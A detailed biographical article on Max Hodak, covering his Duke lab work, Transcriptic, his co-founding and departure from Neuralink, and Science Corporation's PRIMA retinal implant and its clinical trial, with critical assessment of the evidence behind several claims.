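# Max Hodak: career and public writing, from Duke and Transcriptic to Neuralink and Science Corporation

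## Duke, the Nicolelis laboratory and Transcriptic, to 2017

Max Hodak is an American biomedical engineer and entrepreneur. He runs Science Corporation, which he co-founded in 2021 and which makes a retinal implant. He previously co-founded Neuralink with Elon Musk and was its president until early 2021. Both companies build brain-computer interfaces, which he first worked on as an undergraduate at Duke University in North Carolina.

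A brain-computer interface (BCI), also called a brain-machine interface, is a device that reads signals from the nervous system, writes signals into it, or does both. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which a nearby electrode can detect. In the primary motor cortex, which sends movement commands to the spinal cord, a neuron's spike rate changes with the animal's movement. A decoder is a program that turns this recorded activity into a command, such as a cursor movement. To build one, researchers typically record neurons while a monkey moves a cursor with a joystick, fit a statistical relation between the spike rates and the movement, then disconnect the joystick and let the decoder move the cursor.

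The monkey watches the cursor throughout, and its brain adapts to the decoder. Hodak said in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2026), an interview with the startup accelerator whose programme he had once attended, that the first experiments relied on this adaptation alone, without fitting a decoder. The experimenters picked a few neurons, fixed a rule (more firing from this one moves the cursor up, more from that one moves it down) and left the brain to work it out. Hodak puts motor decoders at about 10 bits per second, compared with roughly 20 for typing and 40 for speech, and says he would not have brain surgery for that level of performance.

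### The Nicolelis laboratory

At Duke, this work took place in the laboratory of the neurobiologist Miguel Nicolelis. *Active tactile exploration enabled by a brain-machine-brain interface* (O'Doherty, Lebedev and colleagues, 2011) describes one of the laboratory's best-documented experiments from Hodak's student years. Two rhesus monkeys steered a cursor or a virtual arm with signals from the motor cortex. Whenever the cursor touched an object on the screen, electrodes sent pulses into the monkey's somatosensory cortex, the area that handles touch.

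Each monkey had four arrays of 96 fine wires. In the full version of the task, three objects looked identical, and the monkey could tell them apart only by the pulses they triggered. The object that earned fruit juice triggered 200-hertz pulses in ten bursts a second, a decoy triggered 400-hertz pulses in five bursts a second, and the third triggered none. The monkey had to use the pulses to find the rewarded object and then hold the cursor over it.

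The decoder was an unscented Kalman filter, which made a fresh estimate of the movement ten times a second. A filter of this kind predicts where the cursor should be from its recent motion, works out what firing rates that prediction implies, and corrects itself by the error:

new estimate = prediction + K × (recorded firing − expected firing)

The gain, K, sets how much weight the Kalman filter gives to the neural recordings relative to its prediction. The "unscented" version can handle neurons whose firing does not vary linearly with movement.

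Each stimulation pulse drowned out the recording electrodes for 5 to 10 milliseconds, so the team alternated between 50 milliseconds of recording and 50 milliseconds of stimulation. The decoder therefore worked from half the spikes.

With a working joystick, both monkeys chose correctly in about 91% of trials. Under brain control, the monkey with more than 200 recorded neurons chose correctly in 74% of trials and the one with 50 neurons in 50%, where guessing would give 33%. The animals still held the disconnected joystick in those sessions. When the researchers took it away, they also relaxed the rules by requiring a shorter hold and removing the penalty for lingering on a wrong object. The first monkey then improved from about one reward a minute to about three, while the second stayed at about two. Duke Health's *Monkeys "Move and Feel" Virtual Objects Using Only Their Brains* describes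 the animals as doing all this without moving any part of their bodies, which fits the easier sessions better than the ones that produced the accuracy figures.

The monkeys were using the pulses, since their performance fell to chance on trials where the stimulator delivered none. But "we don't know what the animals perceived," Nicolelis told Young (2011) for *Monkey brains 'feel' virtual objects*, a Nature News report. In the same report, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, a neuroscientist outside the project, said sensory feedback matters for prosthetic limbs because someone reaching for a glass needs touch, not sight, to know whether it is slipping.

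None of this was Hodak's result. He is not among the paper's seven authors or in its acknowledgments, and the Nicolelis Lab's own list, *Publications*, has no paper under his name.

Most of what is known about Hodak's work in the laboratory comes from his own accounts. The laboratory did not usually take undergraduates, but he recalls in Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness* that he "talked his way" in during his first year. He told Y Combinator that he signed up for an independent study in the chemistry department and used it to get into the primate group, where he worked for Tim Hanson, a graduate student who was later part of Neuralink's founding group. He dates his work on primate interfaces to 2008. According to his profile on Wellfound, a recruiting site for startups, he spent four years working with electrodes implanted in monkeys, studying how neurons encode information, and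 presented at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. On that evidence, he was an undergraduate assistant who presented at a conference, but not a contributor to the laboratory's published findings.

He seems to have valued the laboratory more than the rest of his education. He says classes were "the least important part" in *Founder Spotlight*, a profile by Duke Capital Partners, a Duke investment group that counts him among its portfolio founders. The laboratory let him work there as long as he stayed enrolled.

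### MyFit

Hodak also had a company, MyFit, which made it harder to stay enrolled. *MyFit*, a page from NEA, the venture firm that first invested in 2009, describes an algorithmic tool that estimated a student's chances of getting into particular colleges. The buyer's press release, published as SaaS Newswire's *Naviance Acquires College Recommendation Engine MyFit* (2010), instead describes an engine that used data modelling to find colleges that suited a student academically and socially. These were presumably two uses of one calculation, since a program that can estimate the odds at each college can also help to rank them. Neither page gives the model's inputs or accuracy.

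Accounts differ on when MyFit began. Duke Capital Partners says Hodak started the company in high school, Arena Magazine places it among the ventures of his college years, and the press release gives 2009 as the founding date. According to his Wellfound profile, he wrote matching software in high school to improve his own applications, and it "turned into MyFit two years later". This probably explains the disagreement, as the company itself would then date from his time at Duke.

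After two years at the university, Hodak took leave to run the company. Naviance, which sold college-planning software to schools, announced on 5 October 2010 that it had bought the company. Hodak dates the sale to August, which may also be right, since the October release described the acquisition as "recent". Naviance wanted the engine for its platform, which then reached 6 million high school students. Co-founder Jason Mueller stayed on to manage the product team, while Hodak returned to finish his degree. For two years he flew between Durham and California every week, often overnight to save working hours, and he graduated in biomedical engineering in 2012.

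### Transcriptic

Hodak's next company grew out of a tedious laboratory task. While at college he also worked in a synthetic biology group, where one measurement required him to press a button on a plate reader every three hours for three days. (A plate reader measures the light passing through, or coming from, dozens of small wells of liquid.) He told Y Combinator that a programmer would have automated it. Amazon Web Services was by then renting computing power to companies that no longer wanted to own servers, and he thought biology could work the same way. Each research group was spending heavily on its own instruments and running them in person. In 2012 he founded Transcriptic to build a cloud laboratory, a central robotic laboratory that could run everyone's experiments, with customers specifying the work remotely in software. In SynBioBeta's *Transcriptic* he imagined a world in which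 "two postdocs with a laptop in a coffee shop run a drug company".

The public platform opened in July 2014, according to Campus Technology's *Transcriptic Launches Science-as-a-Service Platform* (2014). It included an API, which let customers' own programs order experiments. The orders used the Autoprotocol format, which the company's page on Hired, another recruiting site, describes as an open standard for writing biological protocols that both people and machines can read.

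An Autoprotocol file has two main parts. The first lists the containers. For a plate-reader job like Hodak's, which might follow bacteria growing in a 96-well plate for three days, this is a single plate, with its type and where it should go afterwards. The second part lists the operations in order. The plate is incubated at 37 degrees for three hours, with shaking, and then its absorbance is measured at 600 nanometres, a standard gauge of how cloudy, and so how crowded, a culture is. A few lines of Python can generate all 24 rounds of these two steps.

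The researcher submits the file and ships the bacteria. At the laboratory, software assigns each operation to a machine in a "work cell", a cluster of instruments with robotics to move samples between them. The plate moves from incubator to reader and back every three hours, day and night, and the researcher receives the measurements over the internet. Including the initial reading, the run produces 25 readings of 96 wells, or 2,400 values. Dataconomy reported that customers could get results within a couple of days for the genetic and biological samples the company handled in its early days.

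Besides saving labour, Transcriptic promised reproducibility, which Hodak discussed at some length in Software Engineering Daily's *Robot Cloud Lab with Max Hodak*. A methods section in a journal might read "incubate overnight", but a machine must be given a number of hours, and a second laboratory with the same file can repeat the same steps. The drawback is that customers can order only what the robots can do. Transcriptic's engineers had to connect instruments that were not designed to work together, in some cases by reverse-engineering the software. According to a case note published by Harvard, the company would also have to teach Autoprotocol to potential clients and build a library of validated protocols, while a competitor, Emerald Cloud Lab, already offered similar services.

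Transcriptic had raised $4.1 million by February 2014, and SynBioBeta's *Transcriptic Raises $13.4 in Series A to Fuel Expansion* reports a later round of $13.4 million, led by the venture firm Data Collective. Two of the new backers had a business interest in Transcriptic's work: Digital Science, which sells research software, and WuXi AppTec, which does laboratory work under contract for drug companies.

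Hodak stepped down as chief executive of Transcriptic in 2017 to join Neuralink. By his account, Transcriptic then had millions of dollars in revenue and had reached "an early promising point".

Transcriptic's most prominent customer was the drug maker Eli Lilly. Duke Capital Partners lists the Lilly partnership among the achievements of Hodak's years in charge, and he may well have started the relationship, but the deal was announced under his successors. Strateos' *News and Media* (Strateos is the company's later name) dates the announcement that Transcriptic would oversee a robotic laboratory for Lilly in San Diego to 24 July 2018, the year after he left the job. SynBioBeta's *DARPA Awards Ginkgo Bioworks and Transcriptic $9.5M* (2018) reported another deal made under his successors in April 2018, an award the two companies shared from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for work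 on AI-driven laboratory robots.

### What became of the company

In spring 2019 Transcriptic merged with 3Scan, a tissue-analysis company, to form Strateos. The Lilly laboratory opened in January 2020, and in June 2021 Strateos raised another $56 million. Its two sites, in Menlo Park and San Diego, then had more than 14,000 square feet of laboratory and over 200 instruments, according to Bio-IT World's *Strateos Makes Cloud Lab Software Available to In-House Labs* (2021).

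But the main news in that article was that Strateos would now sell its software to organisations that ran their own laboratories. Two years later this became the main business. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023) reports that the company, citing customer demand, was turning its focus to automated laboratories on customers' own premises, which customers would run through its LodeStar software. The automation had found buyers, but the shared facility, which was supposed to spare each customer from owning a laboratory, had become a minor part of the business. There is little public news of Strateos after that, and its present state is unclear.

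Hodak told Y Combinator that in the decade since he left, "that promise was not fulfilled", and he called his own years there a slog. In Duke Capital Partners' profile, he says the difficulties of a company "have very little to do with the technology working" and come from organising people and from reasoning under uncertainty that lasts for years.

He therefore advises founders to work for somebody else first. He regards running a startup as an oral tradition that a handful of Silicon Valley companies pass on to their employees, and he thinks he should have worked for someone like Musk before starting his own company. A new employee at such a company learns how it makes decisions about people, how information moves and even how meetings work, and meets the colleagues and investors a founder will later need. He acknowledges that people who start a company without this experience sometimes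 succeed.

The advice is sensible, but Transcriptic is a doubtful example of it. The company hired an industry veteran, Jeff Finer, and enlarged its executive team in 2018, then raised far more money than Hodak had, and the shared laboratory still lost its central place. Cost is at least as good an explanation. The Federation of American Scientists, discussing why academics rarely use cloud laboratories, puts a year's access at $300,000, which very few groups can cover from discretionary funds and which equipment grants are unlikely to pay for. Better management could have lowered that price somewhat, but it would not have given postdocs the grants to pay it.

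## Co-founding and running Neuralink, 2016 to 2021

Hodak was still running Transcriptic in early 2016 when Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, sent him an email headed "crazy question". Elon Musk was starting a brain-computer interface company, and Altman wanted to know who should run it. Hodak told Y Combinator that he first thought of some friends at MIT, then wrote back about an hour later to suggest himself, and Altman introduced him to Musk. In Arena Magazine's shorter version, Altman was the one who thought of Hodak, recommending him when Musk asked for someone "great". Hodak also suspects that Musk had heard his name from other people.

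Musk already had the idea and the name. Through the second half of 2016, a group whose membership changed over time met about one evening a week and became Neuralink. The company dates from June 2016, and Hodak helped start it while still chief executive of Transcriptic, a post he held until 2017.

Musk's eight co-founders were Hodak, Tim Hanson, Philip Sabes, Tim Gardner, Paul Merolla, Benjamin Rapoport, Dongjin Seo and Vanessa Tolosa. Hodak had worked for Hanson in the Duke laboratory, and Hanson had since gone to work with Sabes, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Rapoport led the surgical team and Tolosa developed the implant's materials. Hodak, at 28, had more startup experience than any of the scientists.

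"Each of the cofounders wanted something different" from the company, Hanson told Kahn and Vanian (2022) for *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup*, a Fortune investigation. Hanson and one other founder leaned towards basic science, and others wanted to treat disease. Hodak thought treatment was important but wanted a device with broad appeal. Musk saw medicine as a step towards a device for healthy people, who he thought would need it to keep up with artificial intelligence. Hodak says this worry about AI was Musk's real motive, and that the company began without a specific technical design. The group eventually settled on thin polymer threads.

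### Threads, a robot and custom chips

The standard brain implant of the time was the Utah Array, a small silicon square with 100 stiff needles. The brain shifts and pulses inside the skull, so stiff needles can damage the tissue. Scar tissue then forms and weakens the signal. A flexible thread moves with the brain and should do less harm, but it is too limp to push into the tissue.

Hanson's solution was a needle that carried each thread into the brain and then withdrew, leaving the thread behind. Hodak credits him with the idea, which Hanson, Diaz-Botia and colleagues, including Sabes, described in a 2019 preprint, *The “sewing machine” for minimally invasive neural recording*. KQED reported that the team was affiliated with Neuralink. A later review, *In Vivo Penetrating Microelectrodes for Brain Electrophysiology*, also traces Neuralink's surgical robot to Hanson's work.

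*An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019) is Neuralink's own account of its device. Each thread is a gold conductor sealed in polyimide, a plastic, and is 4 to 6 micrometres thick and about 20 millimetres long. It carries 32 electrodes, and the largest array had 96 threads, or 3,072 electrodes. Earlier interfaces that let people control cursors, robotic arms or speech synthesisers had used no more than 256 electrodes.

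Each thread ends in a tiny loop. The robot shines violet light on the loop to make its polyimide glow, which helps the cameras guide a needle 24 micrometres wide through the loop. The needle peels the thread off its backing film and carries it into the brain to a chosen depth. It then pulls back so sharply that the thread slips off and stays in place. Software plans the insertions to avoid blood vessels, because damaging them probably contributes to inflammation. The surgeon can adjust each position by hand.

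At full speed the robot can insert six threads, or 192 electrodes, a minute. In 19 operations on rats it averaged 29.6 electrodes a minute, because the surgeons took time to steer around small blood vessels. 87% of insertions succeeded. The insertions took about 45 minutes, enough for roughly 1,330 electrodes, which would have taken seven minutes at full speed.

Signals from neurons are only millionths of a volt, and running a separate wire out of the skull for every electrode would be impractical. Neuralink therefore designed a chip for the implant, with 256 amplifiers and a converter that turned each channel's voltage into a 10-bit number 19,300 times a second. The chip used about 6 milliwatts. The 3,072-electrode version held twelve chips of a slightly earlier design in a package 23 by 18.5 millimetres and sent its data out through a USB-C cable. The chips could also stimulate the brain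 in principle, but the team had not demonstrated this.

Many of the electrodes recorded no spikes. The paper's abstract gives a yield of "up to 70%", but the average over 19 operations, all with a smaller 1,536-channel version, was about 46%. Even that figure is generous, because it includes any electrode on which the software detected more than 0.35 spikes a second, or about one every three seconds. The team estimated the software's false alarms at 0.2 a second. Neighbouring electrodes also often picked up the same spike, so the yield is a poor measure of how many separate neurons the device could follow.

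It was still a large step in scale. In one rat, the robot placed 40 of 44 threads, and about 555 of their 1,280 electrodes (43%) recorded spikes. That is more than twice the total number of electrodes in any of the human interfaces the paper cites. In *The Reconnecting the Hand and Arm with Brain (ReHAB) Commentary*, published with the paper, Kirsch, Ajiboye and Miller (2019) called the approach novel and potentially disruptive. They also noted that older implants tended to stop recording after a limited time, perhaps because the brain reacts to them. Neuralink had good reasons to expect its threads to last longer, but the 2019 paper has no figures on how the share of working electrodes changed over months.

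Musk is the paper's only named author. According to Kahn and Vanian, he thought his engineers should make products rather than write papers, and other leaders had to talk him into publishing. His sole authorship annoyed the researchers. The sole byline also makes it impossible to judge Hodak's technical contribution from the paper.

### The pigs and the monkey

In August 2020 Musk presented a new version, the Link, in a livestream. It was a sealed disk about the size of a US quarter that sat in a hole in the skull, under the skin. It sent data and recharged wirelessly. It had 64 threads with 16 electrodes each, 1,024 in all, a third as many as the largest array of 2019.

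Removing the cable made the engineering harder. At the 2019 chip's sampling rate, 1,024 channels would produce nearly 200 megabits of raw data a second, while ordinary Bluetooth carries about three. The Link's chips had to process and filter the signals inside the skull so that it could send out far less data, and do this without getting hot. Hodak credits a "smartphone dividend" for making this possible, since Apple, Samsung and others had already paid to develop small, efficient electronics.

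The livestream featured Gertrude, a pig with a Link connected to the part of her brain that handles her snout. As she sniffed, the audience heard her neurons fire. Musk also showed a video in which neural recordings from a pig on a treadmill predicted the positions of its joints. The demonstrations showed that the hardware worked in a large, moving animal but revealed little about the brain. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told Fortune (2020) that the technology for recording neural signals was "decades old".

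On 8 April 2021 Neuralink posted a video of a monkey, Pager, playing the video game Pong with signals from his brain. Researchers had trained monkeys to do much the same since at least 2002, and other monkeys had later controlled robotic arms. The monkeys in the 2011 Duke experiment had also received artificial touch signals as feedback, which Pager did not.

Paul Nuyujukian, who runs Stanford's brain-computer interface laboratory, pointed to the equipment instead. Pager had two Links with 2,048 channels in total, more than 20 times what had been possible before. The decoder could decode clicks as well as movement, and the implants sent their data over Bluetooth to a phone app. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science called the Link and the robot "damn impressive". But he doubted Musk's larger promises, because nobody knows how to use stimulation to send the brain a particular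 piece of information. Moving an electrode by a millimetre can completely change what the patient feels, or make the sensation disappear.

### Who was in charge

Neuralink's 2016 registration named Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, as chief executive, chief financial officer and president. Hodak was also president. In September 2018 the company's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Musk had "no executive or management role" there. They wanted Neuralink exempted from parts of a settlement Musk had reached over his tweets about Tesla, and the commission agreed the next month.

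Former employees described a different arrangement in a companion article, *Neuralink’s leader suddenly departed last year* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022). They said that Musk made the final decisions on strategy, products and deadlines, that Hodak ran the company day to day, and that Birchall had no direct role. Hanson's impression was that Hodak was clearly in charge among the scientific founders.

The Fortune articles rest on interviews with about six former employees. Most asked for anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared Musk's anger. They said Musk at first came in once a week, and later only about twice a quarter, often for a few hours. After Musk's visits, Hodak would tell staff to change priorities, sometimes abruptly. Between visits, senior managers struggled to get Musk's attention, though major decisions needed his approval. Musk also encouraged junior staff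 to email him their complaints, bypassing their managers.

Musk sometimes overruled technical decisions as well. He told one group not to use silver in the electrodes because it might be toxic, although they had planned to seal it in a harmless polymer. He also forbade employees to blame suppliers for delays, so whoever managed a supplier was responsible for its delays.

Animal studies could take months or years, but engineers were under pressure to act within days or weeks and sometimes had to choose an electrode design before the results came in. *Neuralink former employees say Elon Musk applies relentless pressure* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022) quotes Hanson, who left in 2018: "Basic science is basically slow." Problems with the custom chips caused further delay. In 2019 Neuralink hoped to begin human experiments in 2020, but US regulators did not allow a trial until 2023.

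Most of these complaints concern Musk, or Hodak having to carry out decisions he did not control, but one concerns Hodak's own judgement. He put the heads of the software team in charge of building new offices in Fremont, California, a job that involved specialist contractors and environmental permits. Former employees recalled him saying he wanted "to shake things up". After many months of delay, the company gave the job to two managers with backgrounds in mechanical engineering.

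The accounts are one-sided, since Hodak declined to comment and neither Musk nor Neuralink responded. Hanson's criticism is on the record, but he left more than two years before Hodak did. Still, turnover was clearly high. By January 2022, only two of the eight co-founders, Seo and Merolla, remained.

### Hodak's departure

On 1 May 2021, just over three weeks after the Pong video appeared, Hodak tweeted that he was no longer at Neuralink "as of a few weeks ago". He added that he had learned a lot there and remained "a huge cheerleader for the company". He replied "Same" to someone who said they disliked seeing leaders leave a company before it had a product on the market.

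Kahn and Vanian concluded that Hodak did not choose to leave. Their sources said his relationship with Musk had become untenable as the company fell further behind schedule, which makes a dismissal plausible. But the reply is weak evidence of a dismissal. Hodak could equally have resigned because he could no longer work with Musk, then regretted leaving before there was a product. Christian's Futurism article, *Neuralink Co-Founder Leaves Company For Unknown Reasons*, described the reply as an apparent shot at Musk but left open whether Hodak had quit or been fired. Neither Hodak nor Musk has publicly explained the departure.

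Hodak has since spoken well of Musk and the company. He calls Neuralink "the ultimate startup PhD", meaning that it taught him how to run a technically complex company with people from many disciplines. He also says that Musk saw what was coming in AI much earlier and more clearly than most people, and he advises founders to work for someone like Musk first.

### Nicolelis's criticism

Hodak's former professor, Miguel Nicolelis, was much less generous. Soon after Hodak left, Nicolelis told Yarlagadda, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink is "bad science fiction," brain science pioneer says*, that the company had done nothing he considered innovative. He said his own laboratory had used wireless implants in monkeys since 2014 and that Neuralink was taking credit for decades of other people's work. He dismissed the surgical robot as a "beautiful gizmo". As a physician, he questioned whether patients needed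 such invasive surgery when devices outside the brain might be enough. He also thought the implants had only a "boutique market", too small to justify the money going into them.

An anonymous source replied in the same article that Neuralink might not be inventing new neuroscience but was improving the engineering and bringing it to patients. Hodak later told TechCrunch (2025) that it was "a legitimate criticism" of BCI companies that they do no new neuroscience, since researchers have decoded cursor and robotic-arm control for 30 years. In his view, Neuralink's innovation was to make a device small and efficient enough to implant completely.

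Hodak has a good answer to the charge that Neuralink invented nothing. He points out that earlier devices for this kind of decoding needed a connector through the scalp, where an infection could enter. A wireless transmitter that plugs into such a connector doesn't remove that risk, whereas a sealed implant lets the wound heal. A patient who wants to use the device at home for years would care more about that than about new neuroscience. Nicolelis's criticism is stronger when it concerns Musk's promises of stored memories and downloaded skills, because nothing Neuralink demonstrated in Hodak's time brought them much closer.

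Investors did not share his view of the market. They put $531 million into brain-computing startups in 2021, nearly four times the 2020 total, and several founders credited Musk with making the field respectable to fund.

Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and had worked with more than 30 participants by late November 2026. One of them, a man with the paralysing disease ALS, types using brain signals alone. US regulators have now cleared a pivotal trial in people with ALS, the late-stage study that could support an application for approval, but the implant remains experimental.

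## Founding and leading Science Corporation since 2021

Hodak started Science Corporation in 2021, within months of leaving Neuralink, with co-founders who had also worked there. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) lists one of them, Alan Mardinly, as an inventor with Hodak on a Neuralink patent. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, provided the first funding. By 21 July the company had reported raising $47.3 million, according to PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026).

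Science first worked on the Science Eye, a device for people with retinitis pigmentosa (an inherited disease of the retina) or macular degeneration. Medical Device Network describes it as a gene therapy combined with an implanted panel of microscopic LEDs. The therapy would make nerve cells in the retina respond to light, a technique called optogenetics, and the panel would then activate those cells in patterns.

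The company also bought a chip foundry in North Carolina that makes MEMS, microscopic electrical and mechanical parts produced with chipmaking methods. Trouble with custom chips had delayed Neuralink, so Hodak had good reason to want his own factory. The foundry also takes outside orders, and Science sells probes and recording equipment to other laboratories, a business that resembles Transcriptic's shared laboratory.

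In 2024 Science bought the PRIMA retinal implant from Pixium Vision, a struggling French company, for an undisclosed price. Daniel Palanker, a Stanford professor, had invented the implant, and Pixium had taken it into human trials. PRIMA became Science's main product.

### How PRIMA works

In a healthy eye, photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals, which travel through bipolar cells to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration, kills the photoreceptors in the centre of the retina. People with it lose the ability to read and recognise faces but keep their side vision. Most of their bipolar and ganglion cells survive, so PRIMA can do the job of the missing photoreceptors.

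A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a pocket computer adjusts the contrast, brightness and zoom. A projector in the glasses then sends the picture to the implant in near-infrared light, 30 times a second. The implant is a silicon chip 2 millimetres square and 30 micrometres thick, which a surgeon has placed under the damaged patch of retina. It has 378 pixels, each 100 micrometres wide. Like tiny solar cells, two photodiodes in each pixel convert the light into a pulse of current, which flows from an electrode in the middle of the pixel to a mesh around its edge. The current stimulates nearby bipolar cells, and the signal then travels along its natural route through the ganglion cells and the optic nerve to the brain.

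The projected light carries both the picture and the power, so the chip needs no battery or cable. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* explains that ordinary daylight would be far too weak to drive the chip, which is why the system needs a camera and projector. The light is infrared so that the surviving photoreceptors around the patch do not respond to it. The lenses are clear, so the wearer sees the artificial image in the centre and keeps natural vision around it.

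Hodak thinks the bipolar cells are a better place to send a signal than the optic nerve or the visual cortex. At this stage the signal is still close to a picture, so a bright spot on the chip can produce a bright spot in the same part of the visual field. The retina then compresses the output of more than 100 million photoreceptors into about a million nerve fibres, and different kinds of ganglion cell carry information about different features of the scene. PRIMA leaves this coding to the patient's retina, whereas an implant that stimulated the optic nerve would have to imitate it. The code in the cortex is even more complex, and stimulation there tends to produce isolated flashes of light.

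Results from an earlier implant, Argus II, give this argument some support. Argus II sat on the inner surface of the retina and stimulated ganglion cells, including fibres passing by from elsewhere, which distorted the image. Its best reported acuity was about 20/1,260, meaning that the user had to be 20 feet away to see what a normal eye sees at 1,260 feet. PRIMA's average without zoom is 20/417. But Argus II also had far fewer and more widely spaced electrodes, so the choice of cell explains only part of the difference. Stimulating Hodak's preferred layer also can't help people who have lost the optic nerve or the whole eye, because for them the signal has to go directly into the brain.

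### The trial

The main evidence for PRIMA comes from a trial that Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025) published in the New England Journal of Medicine as *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*. Surgeons at 17 sites in five European countries implanted the chip in 38 people, whose average age was 79. All had geographic atrophy in both eyes and visual acuity of 20/320 or worse in the eye to be treated.

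The paper credits Science with designing the trial, but Science must have inherited much of it. The company presented three-year results in October 2026, so the participants included in those results had their surgery by October 2023, before Science bought PRIMA.

Success in the trial meant gaining at least 10 letters, or two lines, on a standard eye chart. After a year, 26 of the 32 people assessed (81%) had achieved this. Three others had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. If all six counted as failures, the success rate would be 68%. The average gain was 25.5 letters and the largest was 59. Without the glasses, the participants' vision was the same as before surgery.

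Nineteen people, half of those who had the implant, had a total of 26 serious adverse events. The most common was raised pressure in the eye, and others included retinal tears, macular holes and bleeding. All were related to the surgery, or to the surgery and the device together. Of the 21 that occurred in the first two months, 20 cleared up within two months. Four of the 26 were severe, two of them in one participant. The damaged area also grew by 8.5 square millimetres in treated eyes, compared with 2.5 in the other eyes, and the researchers attribute the greater growth to the surgery.

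The trial had no control group. The researchers compared each participant's vision with the glasses, which also magnify, to the same person's vision before surgery. Without zoom, PRIMA's resolution was about as good as the side vision the participants already had, so most of their improvement on the chart depended on zoom, which they could set up to 12 times. A tenfold zoom turns 20/420 into 20/42, about the smallest print that anyone in the trial read.

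The trial does not show exactly how much of the 25-letter gain came from the chip, because it had no control group with magnifying glasses and no implant. The closest comparison in the paper is with older low-vision aids, which typically bring a gain of about 12 letters, or half of PRIMA's. The chip probably does add something important, since 30 of the 32 people perceived light in a part of the eye that had been blind, and PRIMA can magnify the centre without disturbing the view around it.

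It is also unclear how much the device changed people's lives. At home, 27 of the 32 could read letters, numbers or words with it, and 22 reported medium or high satisfaction. Scores on a standard questionnaire about the effects of poor vision showed no change, although the researchers warn that the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little. Science analysed the data itself, and Palanker was one of the two senior authors who vouched for the analysis.

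### Was it the first?

Hodak's description of PRIMA as the first restoration of form vision is wrong if taken literally. Form vision means seeing shapes such as letters instead of isolated flashes. In 2010 a German team led by Eberhart Zrenner reported that a man blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, using a chip under his retina, had read large letters and combined them into words. Some users of Argus II later did the same.

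PRIMA had restored some sight before Science existed, in a study of five people that Palanker and his colleagues published in 2020. According to *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, all five saw white or yellow patterns where they had been blind. Three had acuities between 20/460 and 20/550 and could reliably recognise sequences of letters.

The narrower claim that PRIMA was the first treatment to restore useful central vision in geographic atrophy is well supported. Approved drugs only slow the disease, and an editorial published with the trial called PRIMA "the first treatment to restore vision" in people with its advanced form. People who read with PRIMA also saw much finer detail than Argus II users, and most of the people assessed benefited.

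Hodak again claimed a first in Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial* (2026), calling the results "the first multi-year durability data for a BCI that restores form vision". But a four-year follow-up of the five-person study had appeared in 2024.

The new results are encouraging, but less so than they seem. The average gain was 29 letters after three years, up from 24.5 after one, but only 18 people were assessed. If those who did badly were more likely to drop out, the average could rise without anyone's sight improving. The share who gained at least 15 letters was 78% both times. PRIMA was working better at month 36 than at month six, as Hodak said, but much of that improvement had come by month 12, as people learned to use the device. The safety finding is firmer. Among the 27 people followed for safety, only three serious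 adverse events occurred after the first year.

### Sales, approvals and ownership

In July 2026, PRIMA received its CE mark, the certificate a device needs for sale in the European Union. Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces European Commercial Launch of PRIMA*, dated 22 July, says the mark covers 30 countries and the first commercial implant would be in Germany. Dina (2026) reports in *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m* that PRIMA was available in Germany by November. Wider use will depend partly on reimbursement from public health systems and insurers, for which Science is applying one country at a time.

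In the United States, PRIMA was still under review in early December 2026. Science is seeking a Humanitarian Device Exemption, a route for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 Americans a year. It requires evidence of safety and probable benefit rather than the usual proof of effectiveness, so the lack of a control group should matter less. Geographic atrophy affects about five million people worldwide, but Science persuaded the regulator that advanced disease in both eyes is uncommon enough to qualify. The company is also testing PRIMA in people with Stargardt disease, an inherited condition that destroys central vision.

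In its official biography of Max Hodak, Science Corporation calls PRIMA the first brain-computer interface to become widely available. Whether that is true depends on how the term is defined. If it covers a device that sends signals into the retina, it should also cover cochlear implants, which send signals into the auditory nerve and which hundreds of thousands of people already had.

Hodak's rule for such products is that an implant belongs to the patient, works offline and needs no subscription. This matters to blind people because Second Sight stopped supporting its Argus II implant when money ran short, leaving users with devices that nobody would repair or upgrade. PRIMA's patients might have been in the same position if nobody had bought the device from Pixium.

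The rule would prevent a company from switching off a patient's sight over an unpaid bill or a failed server, but it would not fully protect patients from a bankruptcy. Although the chip has no battery to run down, it is useless without the glasses and pocket computer, which someone would have to keep making.

### The biohybrid interface

PRIMA works because the eye has a layer of cells that is convenient to stimulate. Hodak's plan for the rest of the brain is more radical, because even a thin electrode kills some cells on its way in. Science Corporation's November 2024 essay *Biohybrid neural interfaces* gives the example of destroying 10,000 cells to record from 1,000. A badly injured patient might accept that, but the damage grows with every electrode added, so electrodes are a poor way to reach millions of neurons.

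Science wants to add neurons to the brain instead of wires. It would grow them from stem cells, engineer them to respond to light, and fix them in a scaffold that rests on the brain's surface. The cell bodies stay in the device, and only their fibres grow down into the tissue, where they form synapses, the junctions through which neurons communicate.

Science Corporation's *Biohybrid* shows each engineered neuron held between a microscopic LED and an electrode. The device writes a signal by flashing the LED, which makes the engineered neuron fire and pass the activity through its fibres to the patient's own neurons. It reads a signal when the patient's neurons make the engineered neuron fire and the electrode picks up the spike. The company intends to use hundreds of thousands of LEDs and electrodes.

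The first patient to receive a purpose-built brain-computer interface, in 1996, was implanted with a small glass cone containing chemicals that encouraged neurons to grow into it, and it worked. Science's version also includes the neurons, so the company can choose and modify them beforehand.

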